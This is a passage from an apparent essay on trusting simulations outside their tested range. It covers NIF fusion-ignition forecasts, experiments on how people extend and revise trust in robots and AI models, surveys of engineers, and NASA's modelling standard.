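At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California, 192 lasers heat the inside of a metal cylinder the size of a pencil eraser. The cylinder gives off X-rays that crush a tiny capsule of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, until some of their nuclei fuse. The National Academy of Sciences defines ignition as the point at which the fusion releases more energy than the lasers delivered.

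Livermore physicists had used simulations since the 1970s and compared them with experiments on smaller lasers. Nova, the largest of those lasers, delivered 120 kilojoules. By 2012 NIF was delivering 1.85 megajoules, about 15 times as much. According to *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (2022), physicists had predicted that 1 megajoule would be enough for ignition. NIF had passed that figure, but its capsules did not ignite.

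Slides by Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues (2023), titled *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion*, reproduce an analysis of what went wrong in one of the early experiments, which physicists call shots. Other researchers had simulated the shot of 21 March 2012 several times, adding different defects. They measured success by the number of neutrons released, because each fusion of deuterium and tritium produces one:

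| What the simulation included | Neutrons (trillions) |
|---|---|
| A perfectly symmetrical implosion | 33,000 |
| Uneven X-rays only | 3,900 |
| Damage from the film that holds the capsule in place | 2,200 |
| All the defects, in two dimensions | 1,100 |
| All the defects, in three dimensions | 600 |
| The measured result | 420 |

The idealised simulation's result was 79 times too high, and the most complete simulation's was 1.4 times too high. The basic physics held up, but small flaws that matter little in many other devices grew fast enough during the implosion to ruin it. The detailed simulations were run after the shot, so their agreement with it is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would be.

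Changing the design also changed which flaw mattered most. In 2012 the film did the most damage. In a September 2013 shot with a different laser pulse, uneven X-rays alone cut the simulated yield by a factor of 20, and the film alone cut it by a factor of 5. A correction factor learned in 2012 would have corrected the simulation for the wrong flaw.

After the failures, physicists raised their estimates of the laser energy needed for ignition to between 5 and 10 megajoules by the middle of 2022, depending on the model. The estimates had gone from too low to too high, since a shot with 2.05 megajoules achieved ignition a few months later.

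On 8 August 2021, a shot with about 1.9 megajoules of laser energy released 1.35 megajoules, which showed that ignition might be close. The physicists repeated it several times with the same design, but the yields were lower and varied considerably because the targets and laser pulses were never quite identical. Livermore's forecasting team used this variation to predict how the next design would perform.

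Kustowski and colleagues and Kruse, Kur and colleagues describe the steps in *Predicting N221204 observables from an ensemble of N210808 simulations*. The team ran about 30,000 simulations of the 2021 design, varying eight inputs that represent flaws such as uneven X-rays or capsule material mixing into the fuel. These simulations were too slow for the next step, which needs about a million runs, so the team trained a neural network to imitate them. The team then used the network to search for inputs that would reproduce the instrument measurements from each real shot. Combining the results for the 2021 shot and its repeats gave a distribution of likely flaws.

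To forecast the new design, the team adjusted this distribution slightly, ran a few dozen new simulations and retrained the network on them. The network could then predict the design's performance with each plausible combination of flaws. The forecast probability of ignition was the share of combinations for which the predicted energy release exceeded 2.05 megajoules.

The team tuned the uncertain inputs and used the physics model to calculate their effect on the new design, rather than multiplying the output by a correction. Oliver and colleagues similarly put the uncertainty inside the damper rather than adding it to the result. The method relies on the new design having roughly the same flaws as the old one. That was more plausible in 2022 than it would have been in 2012, because the laser energy rose by only about 8 percent and the capsule had a slightly thicker shell.

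Even so, the forecast concerned an outcome that no laboratory had achieved. In *Data-driven Prediction of Scaling and Ignition of Inertial Confinement Fusion Experiments*, Gaffney, Humbird and colleagues explain that the uncertainty is hard to estimate because NIF experiments are few, instruments capture only part of what happens in them, and the results vary at random. Livermore physicist Brian Spears gave a more basic reason three months before the shot, saying in Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Cognitive Simulation* (2022) that the models rest on approximations and "have shortcomings".

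The team finished its forecast in late November 2022 and showed it to the laboratory's leaders a few days before the shot. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* gives the forecast chance of ignition as 50.2 percent, compared with 17.3 percent for the 2021 design. The expected yield was two to three times the 2021 record. On 5 December the shot released 3.15 megajoules, 2.3 times that record and more than the 2.05 megajoules the lasers delivered.

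Later accounts give different probabilities for the successful shot. Kustowski and colleagues' slides from November 2023 give 48 percent, compared with 7 percent for the earlier design. Imperial College London's *Predicting fusion ignition*, the summary of a talk, gives "around 50%" and dates the forecast to a week before the shot. But the abstract of Spears, Brandon and colleagues' *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (2025) gives more than 70 percent and describes it as a prediction made before the experiment.

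Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* offers a likely explanation. It puts the figure at 74 percent and reports that Kelli Humbird, a member of the team, was pleased that later changes to the model's physics had raised the prediction from 50 to 70 percent. If those changes came after the shot, only the 50 percent figure is a forecast. The higher figure may better estimate the design's real chances, but the team could have known the shot's outcome when it made the changes.

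A single event can't prove a 50 percent forecast wrong or strongly confirm it. Humbird made a similar point after the 2022 shot, saying that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model". Spears told insideHPC, in *Due Credit* (2022), that ignition was for the first time the most likely result, but at 50.2 percent it was barely more likely than not. A sceptic who thought the new design no better than the old one would have given ignition a 17.3 percent chance, so the success was 2.9 times as likely on the team's view. Someone who began undecided between the two views should be 74 percent sure of the team's after the success, and would have been 38 percent sure of it after a failure. With the later figures of 48 and 7 percent in place of 50.2 and 17.3, the success would raise confidence to 87 percent.

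According to Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility earns its name for a second time*, physicists deliberately fired at several lower-quality capsules in 2023 to learn how shots fail. Such shots test a forecast built on a distribution of flaws better than another attempt with the best available capsule would. On 30 July 2023, a capsule from a new batch ignited.

Kustowski and colleagues state that later shots with the 2.05-megajoule design confirmed the predictions. Their slides plot the results against the range predicted to contain half of them. If the forecast is good, about half the shots should fall outside that range. If every shot fell inside, the range would be wider than the model's accuracy warranted.

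They also published forecasts for untried designs. They gave one an 83 percent chance of ignition and an even chance of releasing between 2.8 and 7.3 megajoules. They gave another a 93 percent chance of ignition and an even chance of releasing between 6.0 and 9.9 megajoules. These forecasts are riskier than the one in 2022 because several shots with each design could prove them wrong.

Repeated shots are necessary because results still vary widely. The record yield reached 5.2 megajoules in February 2024. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reports that a newer design released 5 megajoules in one shot and 8.6 in another, on 7 April 2025, with a higher-quality target and better laser performance. The second yield was 72 percent higher than the first, so a single shot, good or bad, is weak evidence of a forecast's accuracy. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) also achieved ignition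 at NIF, using a modified target with windows for instruments, and described the result as a step in validating its simulations.

NIF's physicists could revise their trust gradually because a failed prediction used up only a target and some laser time. They then used the failure to improve the next forecast. Columbia's engineers had one case and no opportunity to correct a mistake. The banks had a new result every day, but almost all the results came from the same quiet market until it changed.

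### Why these cases give no failure rate

People investigated Columbia and the banks' models because of the disasters, and they celebrated the December 2022 forecast because the shot succeeded. If engineers extrapolate 1,000 times and go badly wrong 50 times, the failure rate is 5 percent. If investigators then write up 20 of the failures and 2 of the successes, 91 percent of the published cases will be failures. The three cases show some ways extrapolation can go wrong or be corrected, but they can't be used to estimate how often either happens.

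Estimating how often Crater misled engineers outside its limits would require a list of every time they used it there, including the times the shuttle then landed safely. A safe landing would not show that Crater's estimate had been right. Six earlier flights lost foam from the same ramp and landed safely, and on at least one of them the foam hit a booster rocket instead of the wing.

Knowing the outcome also makes it hard to judge the reasoning fairly. If the foam had hit only tiles and the tiles had held, the decision to discount Crater's result might now look like sound judgement, even though the evidence for it would have been just as thin. The 50 percent forecast would have been no worse if the December 2022 shot had released 1.9 megajoules, but few people would have heard of the forecast.

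A single case also can't show how much the model influenced a decision. Columbia's managers believed that foam was not a danger before anyone ran Crater, and a trusted colleague had reassured them without any analysis. A better formula might have given the engineers a stronger argument for taking pictures, but the record doesn't show whether it would have changed the managers' minds.

A usable failure rate would require forecasts for cases outside the tested range, recorded before the outcome, with every result reported. Of the three, Livermore's forecasts come closest, but they all concern one machine and fairly small design changes. By the rule of three, it would take about 60 such extrapolations without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 5 percent, and the result would apply only to similar extrapolations.

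## Experiments on how people extend and revise trust

A long run of successes limits a simulation's failure rate only on cases like those it has already handled, but its users may not read the record so narrowly. Suppose a planner has seen a simulation succeed in 20 routine scenarios and must decide how much those successes count towards a novel one. A running record is a simple model of the planner's trust. Trust is the estimated chance that the simulation will be right next time, and each outcome adds to a tally. If the planner starts by thinking all success rates equally likely, Bayes' rule gives this estimate after s successes in n cases:

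(s + 1) / (n + 2).

Twenty successes out of 20 give 21/22, or 95 percent. One failure after that lowers the estimate to 21/23, or 91 percent.

The planner could keep a separate record for the novel kind of scenario, but it would be empty, so the estimate would still be 1/2. Or the planner could keep one record for everything and expect the simulation to do as well in the novel scenario as in the routine ones. There are many positions in between. For example, if each routine success counts as 0.3 of a success of the novel kind, 20 of them count as six, and the estimate is 7/8. The weight expresses trust transfer as a single number, based on the planner's judgement of how similar the two kinds of scenario are.

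| Weight of a routine success | Estimate for the novel kind after 20 routine successes | The same estimate after one novel failure | Estimate after 1,000 routine successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 88% | 78% | 99.7% |
| 1 | 95% | 91% | 99.9% |

The last column shows the danger of giving routine successes any fixed weight above zero. Enough of them will make the planner almost certain about the novel case, although hospital planners learn little more about a pandemic from ten ordinary winters than from one. A careful planner would cap the total. If the winters could never count for more than two successes in a pandemic, the estimate could not rise above 3/4.

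How much a simulation's performance in routine scenarios counts toward trust in novel ones should depend on whether the same mechanism is at work in both. Researchers study what people's trust depends on in practice by letting them watch a machine do one task and asking how far they trust it with another. These experiments use robots, chatbots and prediction programs rather than decision-support simulations.

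### How far trust spreads

Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, recruited 32 people and used two machines, a real robot that picked up household objects or found its way around a room, and a self-driving car in virtual reality that parked or drove through junctions. Each person sorted 12 tasks by type and difficulty and rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted the machine to do three of them. They then watched it do two tasks, either both well or both badly, and rated the three again.

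People's trust transferred more between tasks of the same type. After a household robot demonstrated a task, trust in the robot for another task of the same type differed from trust in it for the demonstrated task by 0.28 points on average, compared with 1.78 points for a task of the other type. Trust for the other type also changed after the demonstration, but by less, so people gave the demonstration a weight between 0 and 1 when judging those tasks.

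Trust transfer also depended on how difficult people considered the other tasks. Among people who had watched the car succeed, trust in tasks they considered easier differed from trust in the demonstrated task by 1.25 points, compared with 2.43 points for tasks they considered harder. The effect of watching a failure seemed to carry over more to harder tasks than to easier ones, but the evidence for this was weaker.

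A questionnaire about trust in the robot as a whole captured these differences poorly. Its scores correlated strongly with people's trust in tasks like the demonstrated one (0.93 to 0.94), but only moderately with their trust in tasks of the other type (0.5 to 0.6). Likewise, a planner who says "I trust this simulation" may mean only that they trust it for routine use.

Soh and colleagues built models of trust that place tasks at different distances from one another. In one of them, a success raises trust most in the nearest tasks, as if the running record gave less weight to outcomes on less similar tasks. Their models predicted people's trust in new tasks better than models that treat trust as a single number.

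One participant who had seen the robot pick up a bottle trusted it to pick up a can because the bottle and can had similar shapes. Shape is a good guide to what a robot's gripper can handle, but cases that look alike in a simulation can have different mechanisms. Winter storms and tropical cyclones, for example, have similar low pressures but different mechanisms.

People extend trust much less readily when the evidence is a single answer. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them the model's answer to a different question and asked about the first one again. The questions came from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and moral reasoning.

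When the researchers paired questions at random, most pairs changed nobody's estimate, so they trained a program to find pairs that would and concentrated on those. The resulting 18,972 judgements show how people generalise, but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

The program also learned to predict people's reactions. In its predictions, they changed their estimate in 46 percent of cases after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one. For example, it predicted that a wrong answer to a basic question about colour might change people's view of the model's ability in chemistry, but that a right one would not.

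Vafa and colleagues then compared the estimated beliefs with the actual performance of eight language models of the time. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, matched people's expectations best for a user willing to rely on a model that was more likely right than wrong, but worst for a user who demanded 99 percent confidence. People who saw it answer one question well became too sure that it would answer others correctly. The evidence for that reversal is thin, because the eight scores at the 99 percent level ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and the beliefs behind them came from the program rather than directly from people.

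Their explanation of why a better model can be worse to use does not depend on those scores. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. The second model can do everything the first can and more. But someone who sees it solve a hard calculus problem may give it all their mathematics, including single-variable calculus, while users of the first model quickly learn to give it only arithmetic.

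*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, and kept expecting this after seeing evidence to the contrary. This can be reconciled with the finding that most pairs changed nothing if people hold one general opinion of a system and a single answer barely affects it. In the running record, after 20 successes, another success moves a user's opinion by only 0.2 percentage points.

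In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured how trust carries over when people have more evidence to judge by. They gave 240 people ten questions in each of three tasks, in varying order. The same AI assistant helped with all three tasks and was scripted to be right 30 percent of the time on grammar, 60 percent on travel planning and 90 percent on questions about pictures. After each question, participants saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

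Participants carried part of their estimate from one task to the next. Someone whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. If people kept running records, this would mean giving each outcome on the old task a weight of about 0.07 to 0.1 on the new one. With a weight of 0.1, ten outcomes on the old task would count for about one on the new, and one more success in those ten would raise the estimate for the old task by 8.3 points and the starting estimate for the new one by 3.3. This translation is rough because people did not update exactly according to the formula.

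Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational choice, which would be right if accuracy on grammar carried no information about accuracy on travel. The researchers knew this was true of their script, but the participants could not have known, so giving accuracy on grammar a small weight was a reasonable guess. The hospital planners cannot get such a script, so they need another reason for whatever weight they choose.

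People's trust also varies between tasks for reasons other than the chance of error. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use one AI agent for five everyday tasks. When the agent wrote and sent an email to a professor, the students' average trust was lowest (3.10 out of 5) and their wish for it to ask permission was highest (4.65). Checking whether an assignment was ready to submit had higher stakes but was easy to verify, and it did not have the same effect.

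The study had only 20 participants, all similar students, so it only weakly suggests that people withhold trust when they can't undo an action and others will see it. Evacuation orders and field hospitals have both features, which may make officials more cautious about a plan without making them better at judging the simulation behind it.

### What people take as a sign of ability

People judge how much one outcome counts by the difficulty of the task as well as by similarity. Failing an easy exam question is stronger evidence of a weak student than failing a hard one. This inference works for students because people tend to find the same questions hard. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people apply the same reasoning to machines when it doesn't hold.

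In one study, researchers took 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests and measured each one's difficulty as the share of people who got it wrong. The average person got 67 percent right. A 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82 percent right, and its success had no relation to how hard people found a problem. The researchers had 222 people predict how a random person would do on various problems, and 911 predict how ChatGPT would do.

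People expected ChatGPT to succeed on about 90 percent of the easiest problems and 65 percent of the hardest. It did worse than they expected on the easy problems and better on the hard ones. After seeing ChatGPT's result on one other problem, people raised their estimates more if it had succeeded on a hard problem than on an easy one, and lowered them more if it had failed on an easy problem than on a hard one.

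These beliefs affected later choices. In another experiment, participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI. The AI succeeded 66 percent of the time on both sets of problems, while people succeeded 78 percent of the time on the first set and 23 percent on the second. The best plan was to use people for the first set and the AI for the second, which gives 72 percent overall if the sets are equally large, compared with 66 percent for using the AI for everything.

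After the 60 decisions, participants chose a plan for future problems. Of the 59 who had used an AI with a name and a human manner, 34 percent chose to give it every problem and 55 percent chose the best plan. Of the 58 who had used the same AI presented as a "black box", 15 percent chose to give it every problem and 73 percent chose the best plan. So the human-like presentation made it harder to learn a simple pattern from many outcomes. This may matter for simulations whose agents hold conversations, since a user impressed by the dialogue might assume that the agents also hesitate, panic or obey as people do.

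The conditions were good for learning, but participants saw only the result of the option they had picked. Someone who always gave the first set to the AI never learned that people would have done better on it. Planners also see only the result of the option they chose. A university that opens an extra gate, for example, never sees how the same crowd would have left with it shut.

Dreyfuss and Raux also studied a parenting chatbot. They showed 905 current or expecting parents real answers that had failed to help, in pairs that other parents had rated equally useless. For example, if a parent asked which brand of car seat to buy, one answer might explain where to install a car seat and the other might recommend baby food. The less sensible mistakes lowered parents' belief in the chatbot's accuracy by 80 percent more than the others did. When offered a link to either the chatbot or some articles,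 39 percent of parents who had seen the less sensible mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49 percent of the others. The chatbot was highly accurate overall.

A later experiment did not find the same sensitivity to mistakes on easy tasks. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI to draw a diagram from a written description. The AI failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI, which would earn them 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

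The two results may differ because people saw different amounts of evidence. The people predicting ChatGPT's mathematics saw only one outcome, so the difficulty of that problem was one of the few clues they had. In the diagram experiment, people saw ten outcomes arranged roughly by difficulty, then a summary of the error rate. Anthis and colleagues suggest that users may accept a strange pattern of errors once they can see it clearly. This is encouraging for simulations, because a developer can show users where a model fails as well as how often, at least inside the tested range.

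### Giving up after an error, or barely reacting

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported experiments on what they called algorithm aversion. Participants watched a statistical model, a person, both or neither make forecasts, then chose whether the model's or the person's future forecasts would determine their pay. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the person. People lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistakes.

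The running record makes such a reaction look excessive, since after 20 successes one failure should lower the estimate by only four points. But this estimate counts all failures equally, and some are much more informative than others. If the bed program had been wrong in the week when a flood closed 150 beds, the likelihoods given earlier would lower the planners' confidence in it for a pandemic from 50 percent to 10. Abandoning a simulation after one error can therefore be sensible if the error exposes a fault in the mechanism that matters. The participants studied by Dietvorst and his co-authors, however, rejected a forecaster that had made errors in favour of one that had made more.

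Biswas and colleagues found that people underreacted to an AI's right and wrong answers. Before each task, they asked participants what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right and what they would believe if it were wrong. They used these replies to work out how firmly each person held their opinion, expressed as a number of imagined earlier outcomes, and then calculated how far Bayes' rule would move that person after each real outcome. People moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the rule implied, so they updated less than their own replies had suggested they would.

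Suppose a user initially estimates that the AI is right 80 percent of the time and gives that estimate the weight of eight earlier outcomes. The AI then answers three of ten questions correctly. Bayes' rule lowers the estimate to (6.4 + 3) / (8 + 10), or 52 percent. A user who lowered it by half as much would still be at about 66 percent, more than twice the success rate they had just seen.

People can be slow to change their beliefs and still abandon a tool quickly. Dietvorst's participants chose between two forecasters, and a small drop in confidence is enough to reverse a close choice. Biswas and colleagues asked for an estimate after every question, which may have made people see each outcome as one among many.

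The bids in the diagram experiment also moved little. They averaged 27 cents after one failure in ten, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Bidding 27 cents for a 50-cent reward makes sense if the participant thinks the chance of success is at least 54 percent, and bidding 21 cents makes sense if it is at least 42 percent. The implied chance of success therefore fell by 12 points while the error rate rose by 40. Some of that caution is reasonable, because participants had to write the description themselves and might have doubted their own part in the result.

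Both tendencies can cause trouble for people who use a simulation. A planner who reacts slowly will keep trusting a model that has begun to fail, as a bank might have done in the first weeks of a crisis. A planner who rejects a model after one visible mistake may go back to unaided judgement that is worse, and will collect no further evidence about the model.

### Feedback, stated confidence and warnings

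With enough feedback, people can correct for a machine whose stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots. Participants saw an AI's answer to which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence, and judged whether the answer was right. The colours were equally common, so participants could do well only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. They saw the correct answer after each of 50 rounds.

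One group worked with an overconfident AI, which was more likely right than wrong only when it stated more than 75 percent confidence. The group judged the AI correctly 55 percent of the time in the first ten rounds and 87 percent in the last ten. A group with an underconfident AI and another with an ordinary AI improved about as much.

A fourth group had a harder problem, because their AI was more often right when it was less confident. The group improved from 42 to 69 percent. Of its members, 44 percent never learned to do well, compared with fewer than 15 percent in each of the other groups. Li and Steyvers estimate that those who failed to learn ended up ignoring the confidence figure, while those who succeeded took lower confidence to mean the AI was more likely to be right.

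A confidence signal can mislead similarly outside the tested range. For example, the failed forecasts of Hurricane Lee agreed closely, and that agreement could have misled forecasters. The participants needed dozens of immediate corrections to overcome a misleading signal, and many never did. A forecaster would have to get those corrections from real Category 5 storms.

Developers can also tell people how accurate a system is. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) describes large randomised experiments in which both the stated accuracy and the accuracy people saw affected their trust. A stated accuracy of 95 percent for the bed program would help in ordinary winters but could mislead in a pandemic.

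In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), 272 people predicted strangers' incomes with help from an AI. Telling them about the AI's strengths and weaknesses seemed to help them match their trust to its reliability slightly better than showing them its confidence in each prediction. A hospital planner needs this kind of information because it can distinguish the reliability of a bed program's bookkeeping from that of its discharge rule.

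*Warnings and Endorsements*, by DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues, reports the closest laboratory parallel to a routine record followed by a novel case. Participants adjusted an AI's predictions, some for cases like its training data, where it did well, and others for unusual cases, where it tended to err. Participants should have made larger corrections in the unusual cases, but those who saw both kinds made corrections that were too similar. Their answers were 143 to 176 percent further from the best possible prediction than those of participants who saw only one kind.

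A mixture of ordinary and unusual cases can be harder than unusual cases alone. Suppose, as an invented example, that the bed program is right in ordinary weeks and 100 beds too low in crowded ones. A planner who works only in crowded weeks learns to add 100 beds, and one who works only in ordinary weeks learns to add nothing. If a planner who sees both settles on always adding 50, the estimate is wrong by 50 beds every week.

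A simple warning that a case lay outside the AI's training data reduced people's distance from the best prediction by 35 percent on average. A simple message that a case lay inside the training data reduced the distance by 28 percent, and using both reduced it by 49 percent. The benefit held up for cases only slightly outside the range.

A tool can produce the warnings in *Warnings and Endorsements* automatically by comparing a new case with the data, and engineers could add them to most simulations. But such a tool checks only inputs, and a case can be novel in other ways. It would not flag the hospital's hotel plan, for example, because the plan's inputs are all ordinary. It could also warn too often. In a model with dozens of inputs, almost every case has at least one input outside the range of the data, so warnings would appear every day and carry no information.

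People may also learn to ignore warnings. *Warning* (2026), in the *Journal of Behavioral Decision Making*, describes conditions under which a useful warning makes things worse. A warning draws attention to an action that usually pays off, such as texting while driving, since most drivers who text send their message and arrive safely. People who learn from their own experience give too little weight to rare bad outcomes. If planners ignore a range warning ten times and the simulation is right each time, they have been rewarded for ignoring it.

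### Why rare events give almost no feedback

The participants who learned to interpret an AI's confidence used an AI that was wrong half the time, so each of them saw about 25 errors in nine minutes. If the AI had made errors only on one kind of case, which came up on average once in 100 rounds, 61 percent of participants would have finished all 50 rounds without seeing that kind of case, and everything they believed about it would have come from other cases.

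One or two rare events are too few to show how well a simulation handles them. Suppose one simulation always gets pandemics right and another gets them right half the time. The second has a 1 in 32 chance of being right five times in a row, so it takes about five pandemics to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. At one pandemic every ten years, that takes half a century, and the hospital will have replaced its program long before then.

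Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found in three experiments that people who get little feedback on a model's performance rely on it more if it agrees with them on cases where they feel sure. Agreement can be a good substitute for feedback. If a person and a model each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80 percent of the time and make independent mistakes, they agree on 68 percent of the questions, and about 94 percent of those shared answers are right.

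The method fails when person and model make the same mistakes. If their mistakes coincide entirely, they always agree, and agreement leaves the chance of being right at 80 percent. Something like this happened before the May ceremony at the stadium, when both the simulation and the officials' comments on it left out the families. Agreement on familiar cases also gives no reason to trust the model on unfamiliar ones, because people are rarely sure of their own answers to those.

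### From the laboratory to the planning office

Most of these experiments recruited people online, who worked for minutes on tasks that didn't matter to them. The dots experiment paid a cent for each right answer. Vafa and colleagues asked about hypothetical language models, and the robot study showed each person two demonstrations. The stadium officials spent sixteen months with their simulation and were responsible for the safety of about 13,000 people. Higher stakes may make officials more careful, but the months they spent on the project could make them more reluctant to doubt it.

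The officials had knowledge that the laboratory participants lacked. Someone guessing about a chatbot has little to go on besides its record, but an official can ask how fast a simulation's agents walk and whether people in wheelchairs can reach an exit. A planner who understands the parts of a simulation can give a weight of nearly 1 to the part that will carry over to a new scenario and nearly 0 to the part that won't. None of these experiments let people do this, so they may underestimate what informed users can do.

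On the other hand, the researchers in these experiments knew the right answer to every question, so they could say that people updated half as far as they should, or corrected too little. When officials look at a simulated bomb threat, nobody knows the right answer. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, make a related criticism of the typical experiment on people working with AI. Such experiments do not allow for an AI being less accurate on cases unlike its training data, where human judgement might add most.

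The machines also stayed the same while people learned about them, whereas simulations change. The stadium model went through five versions, and each revision, like a novel scenario, raises the question of how much weight to give earlier evidence. When the researchers added the families and kept the walking rules, earlier evidence about walking still counted, but evidence about where the crowd would gather did not. A user who carries over the whole record counts tests that the new version hasn't undergone, while discarding the record throws away evidence about the parts that didn't change.

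Officials seem likely to have the same difficulty as the participants in correcting for a mixture of familiar and unusual cases, because they too see a long run of routine output and an occasional novel scenario from the same program, on the same screen. The participants improved when a message told them which kind of case they were looking at. In a planning office, somebody has to supply that message. If the scenario involves a new action or mechanism, that person has to know the hospital or the stadium, because a check on the inputs won't show that the case is novel.

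## What practitioners report and what engineering standards require

The people in most of those experiments had first encountered the machine only minutes earlier. Engineers and managers who use simulations at work can say what persuaded them to rely on one. Several organisations have also written rules for telling a decision-maker that a scenario is unlike the tested ones, so that the warning doesn't depend on someone happening to notice the difference.

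### What engineers say persuades them

For *On the factors influencing confidence in models and simulations for decision-making* (2024), Schwarzburg, Trauer and Rebentisch asked 40 people to recall a recent case in which a model or simulation contributed to a decision about a product. They recruited engineers, analysts, managers and directors through a network of European carmakers and suppliers, several research institutes and the alumni of an MIT management programme. Just over a third worked in the car industry.

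Thirty-six of the 40 ranked eight factors by how much confidence each had given them in the results. Trust in the modeller, the credibility of the results and the ability to explain them came top, followed by verification and validation, then robustness across a range of test conditions, then estimates of uncertainty. Acceptance or accreditation by an outside body counted for little. Modellers, who can inspect the code, ranked trust in the modeller last. Engineers put it at or near the top, as did executives, who can often judge only the person who wrote the code.

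The survey's eight options did not include a record of success on similar cases, so we can't tell from it how such a record would rank. The closest option, robustness across test conditions, ranked fifth. The researchers also grouped their questions about the model into five factors. One, which they called "history", covered the model's intended use, fidelity to the real system, reusability and maintenance, but not how often it had been right. Respondents' overall confidence was most closely related to the model's validity, the modeller's integrity, and the respondents' own trusting nature and awareness of risk.

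People with less than two years' experience of a type of model relied on it least, and those with 13 years or more relied on it most. Long experience may include many routine successes. People who came to distrust a type of model may also have stopped using it.

The correlation between confidence and reliance was 0.52, but with only 38 answers the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.24 to 0.72. The researchers also report that people relied significantly more on simulations whose input data came from the case at hand, which would matter for novel scenarios because they lack such data. However, the two averages were 3.53 and 3.47, with standard errors of 0.14 and 0.24, and chance could easily produce a gap that small.

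Self-report has limits that a larger sample would not remove. Respondents described cases in which a simulation had helped them make a decision, so few described a simulation they had rejected. Their confidence averaged about 4.2 out of 5, which leaves little variation to explain. They may also not know what influenced them. A human-like presentation changed people's choices in one of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, yet few people would list it as a reason to trust an AI. Most importantly, nobody checked whether the simulations had been right, so the survey can't show whether anyone's trust was calibrated.

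### Trust in the modeller

The survey built on a framework that Chaudhari, Rebentisch and Rhodes set out in *Confidence in Models and Simulations*. They combined a literature review with interviews of 20 engineers and managers at a large North American carmaker. The framework sorts the sources of confidence into features of the model, such as its accuracy; of the modeller, such as competence and integrity; and of the decision-maker, such as willingness to take risks. The paper leaves out their analysis of the interviews, so readers can't tell which factors the interviewees raised.

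Harper, Mustafee and Yearworth (2020), in *Facets of Trust in Simulation Studies*, describe trust as developing between the modeller, the model and the user throughout a project. They adopt the idea from management research that people act when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive. If so, hospital planners need more trust to act on the bed program in a pandemic than in an ordinary winter, even though they have less reason to trust it.

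Harper and colleagues later searched 110 papers for healthcare simulations that had changed practice and found four they could use (*The Issue of Trust and Implementation of Results in Healthcare Modeling*, 2022). In all four, the modellers had worked closely with staff. But the sample included no projects whose results staff had ignored, so it can't show that collaboration made the difference. One of the four concerned waiting times for speech therapy, and its recommended changes were cheap and low-risk. Harper and colleagues accept that staff may already have known what the simulation showed.

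Trust in a modeller can be a good guide to a novel scenario if the modeller says where the model stops being reliable. The hospital planners would learn more from a programmer who volunteers that nobody has measured length of stay in full wards than from a sixth winter in which the model did well. But in the survey, the integrity factor also covered being cooperative and communicating well, so a pleasant modeller could raise confidence without improving the model.

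### NASA's rule for leaving the tested range

NASA wrote a standard for models and simulations after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*, by Blattnig, Luckring and colleagues, traces several corrective measures, including the standard, to a team appointed by the agency's administrator. Steele (2007), in *The NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*, explains that, unlike software standards, the standard concentrates on how analysts report results and their credibility. NASA issued an interim version in 2006 and a permanent one in 2008. The current edition, NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), has 43 requirements. NASA strongly recommends it for critical decisions, but each programme decides whether to make it binding.

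Four steps deal with a use that may lie outside the tested range:

1. The developers record what the model is for, the conditions in which it has matched data, and the uses they permit.
2. Anyone who wants to use the model writes down the proposed use and compares it with the permitted ones.
3. If the use goes beyond those limits, the analysts may still proceed, but they must attach a warning to the results. It has to give the limit they exceeded, by how much, and the likely consequences for the results.
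4. When they report to the decision-maker, they include their warnings with at least a rough estimate of the impact. They also give the uncertainty in the results, or state plainly that they have no estimate of it.

For the hospital, the warning might read: "This simulation was tested at 40 to 60 admissions a day and is being used at 100, 67 percent above the highest tested value. Nobody has measured how long patients stay when the wards are full. Each extra day in the average stay adds 100 beds to the number needed." A planner who reads that is unlikely to treat 600 beds as a firm number.

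The rule works only as well as the developers' list of permitted uses. The plan to rent a hotel, for example, has only ordinary inputs, so it passes without a warning if the developers permitted "forecasting winter bed occupancy". It triggers a warning if they added "under present referral and discharge arrangements".

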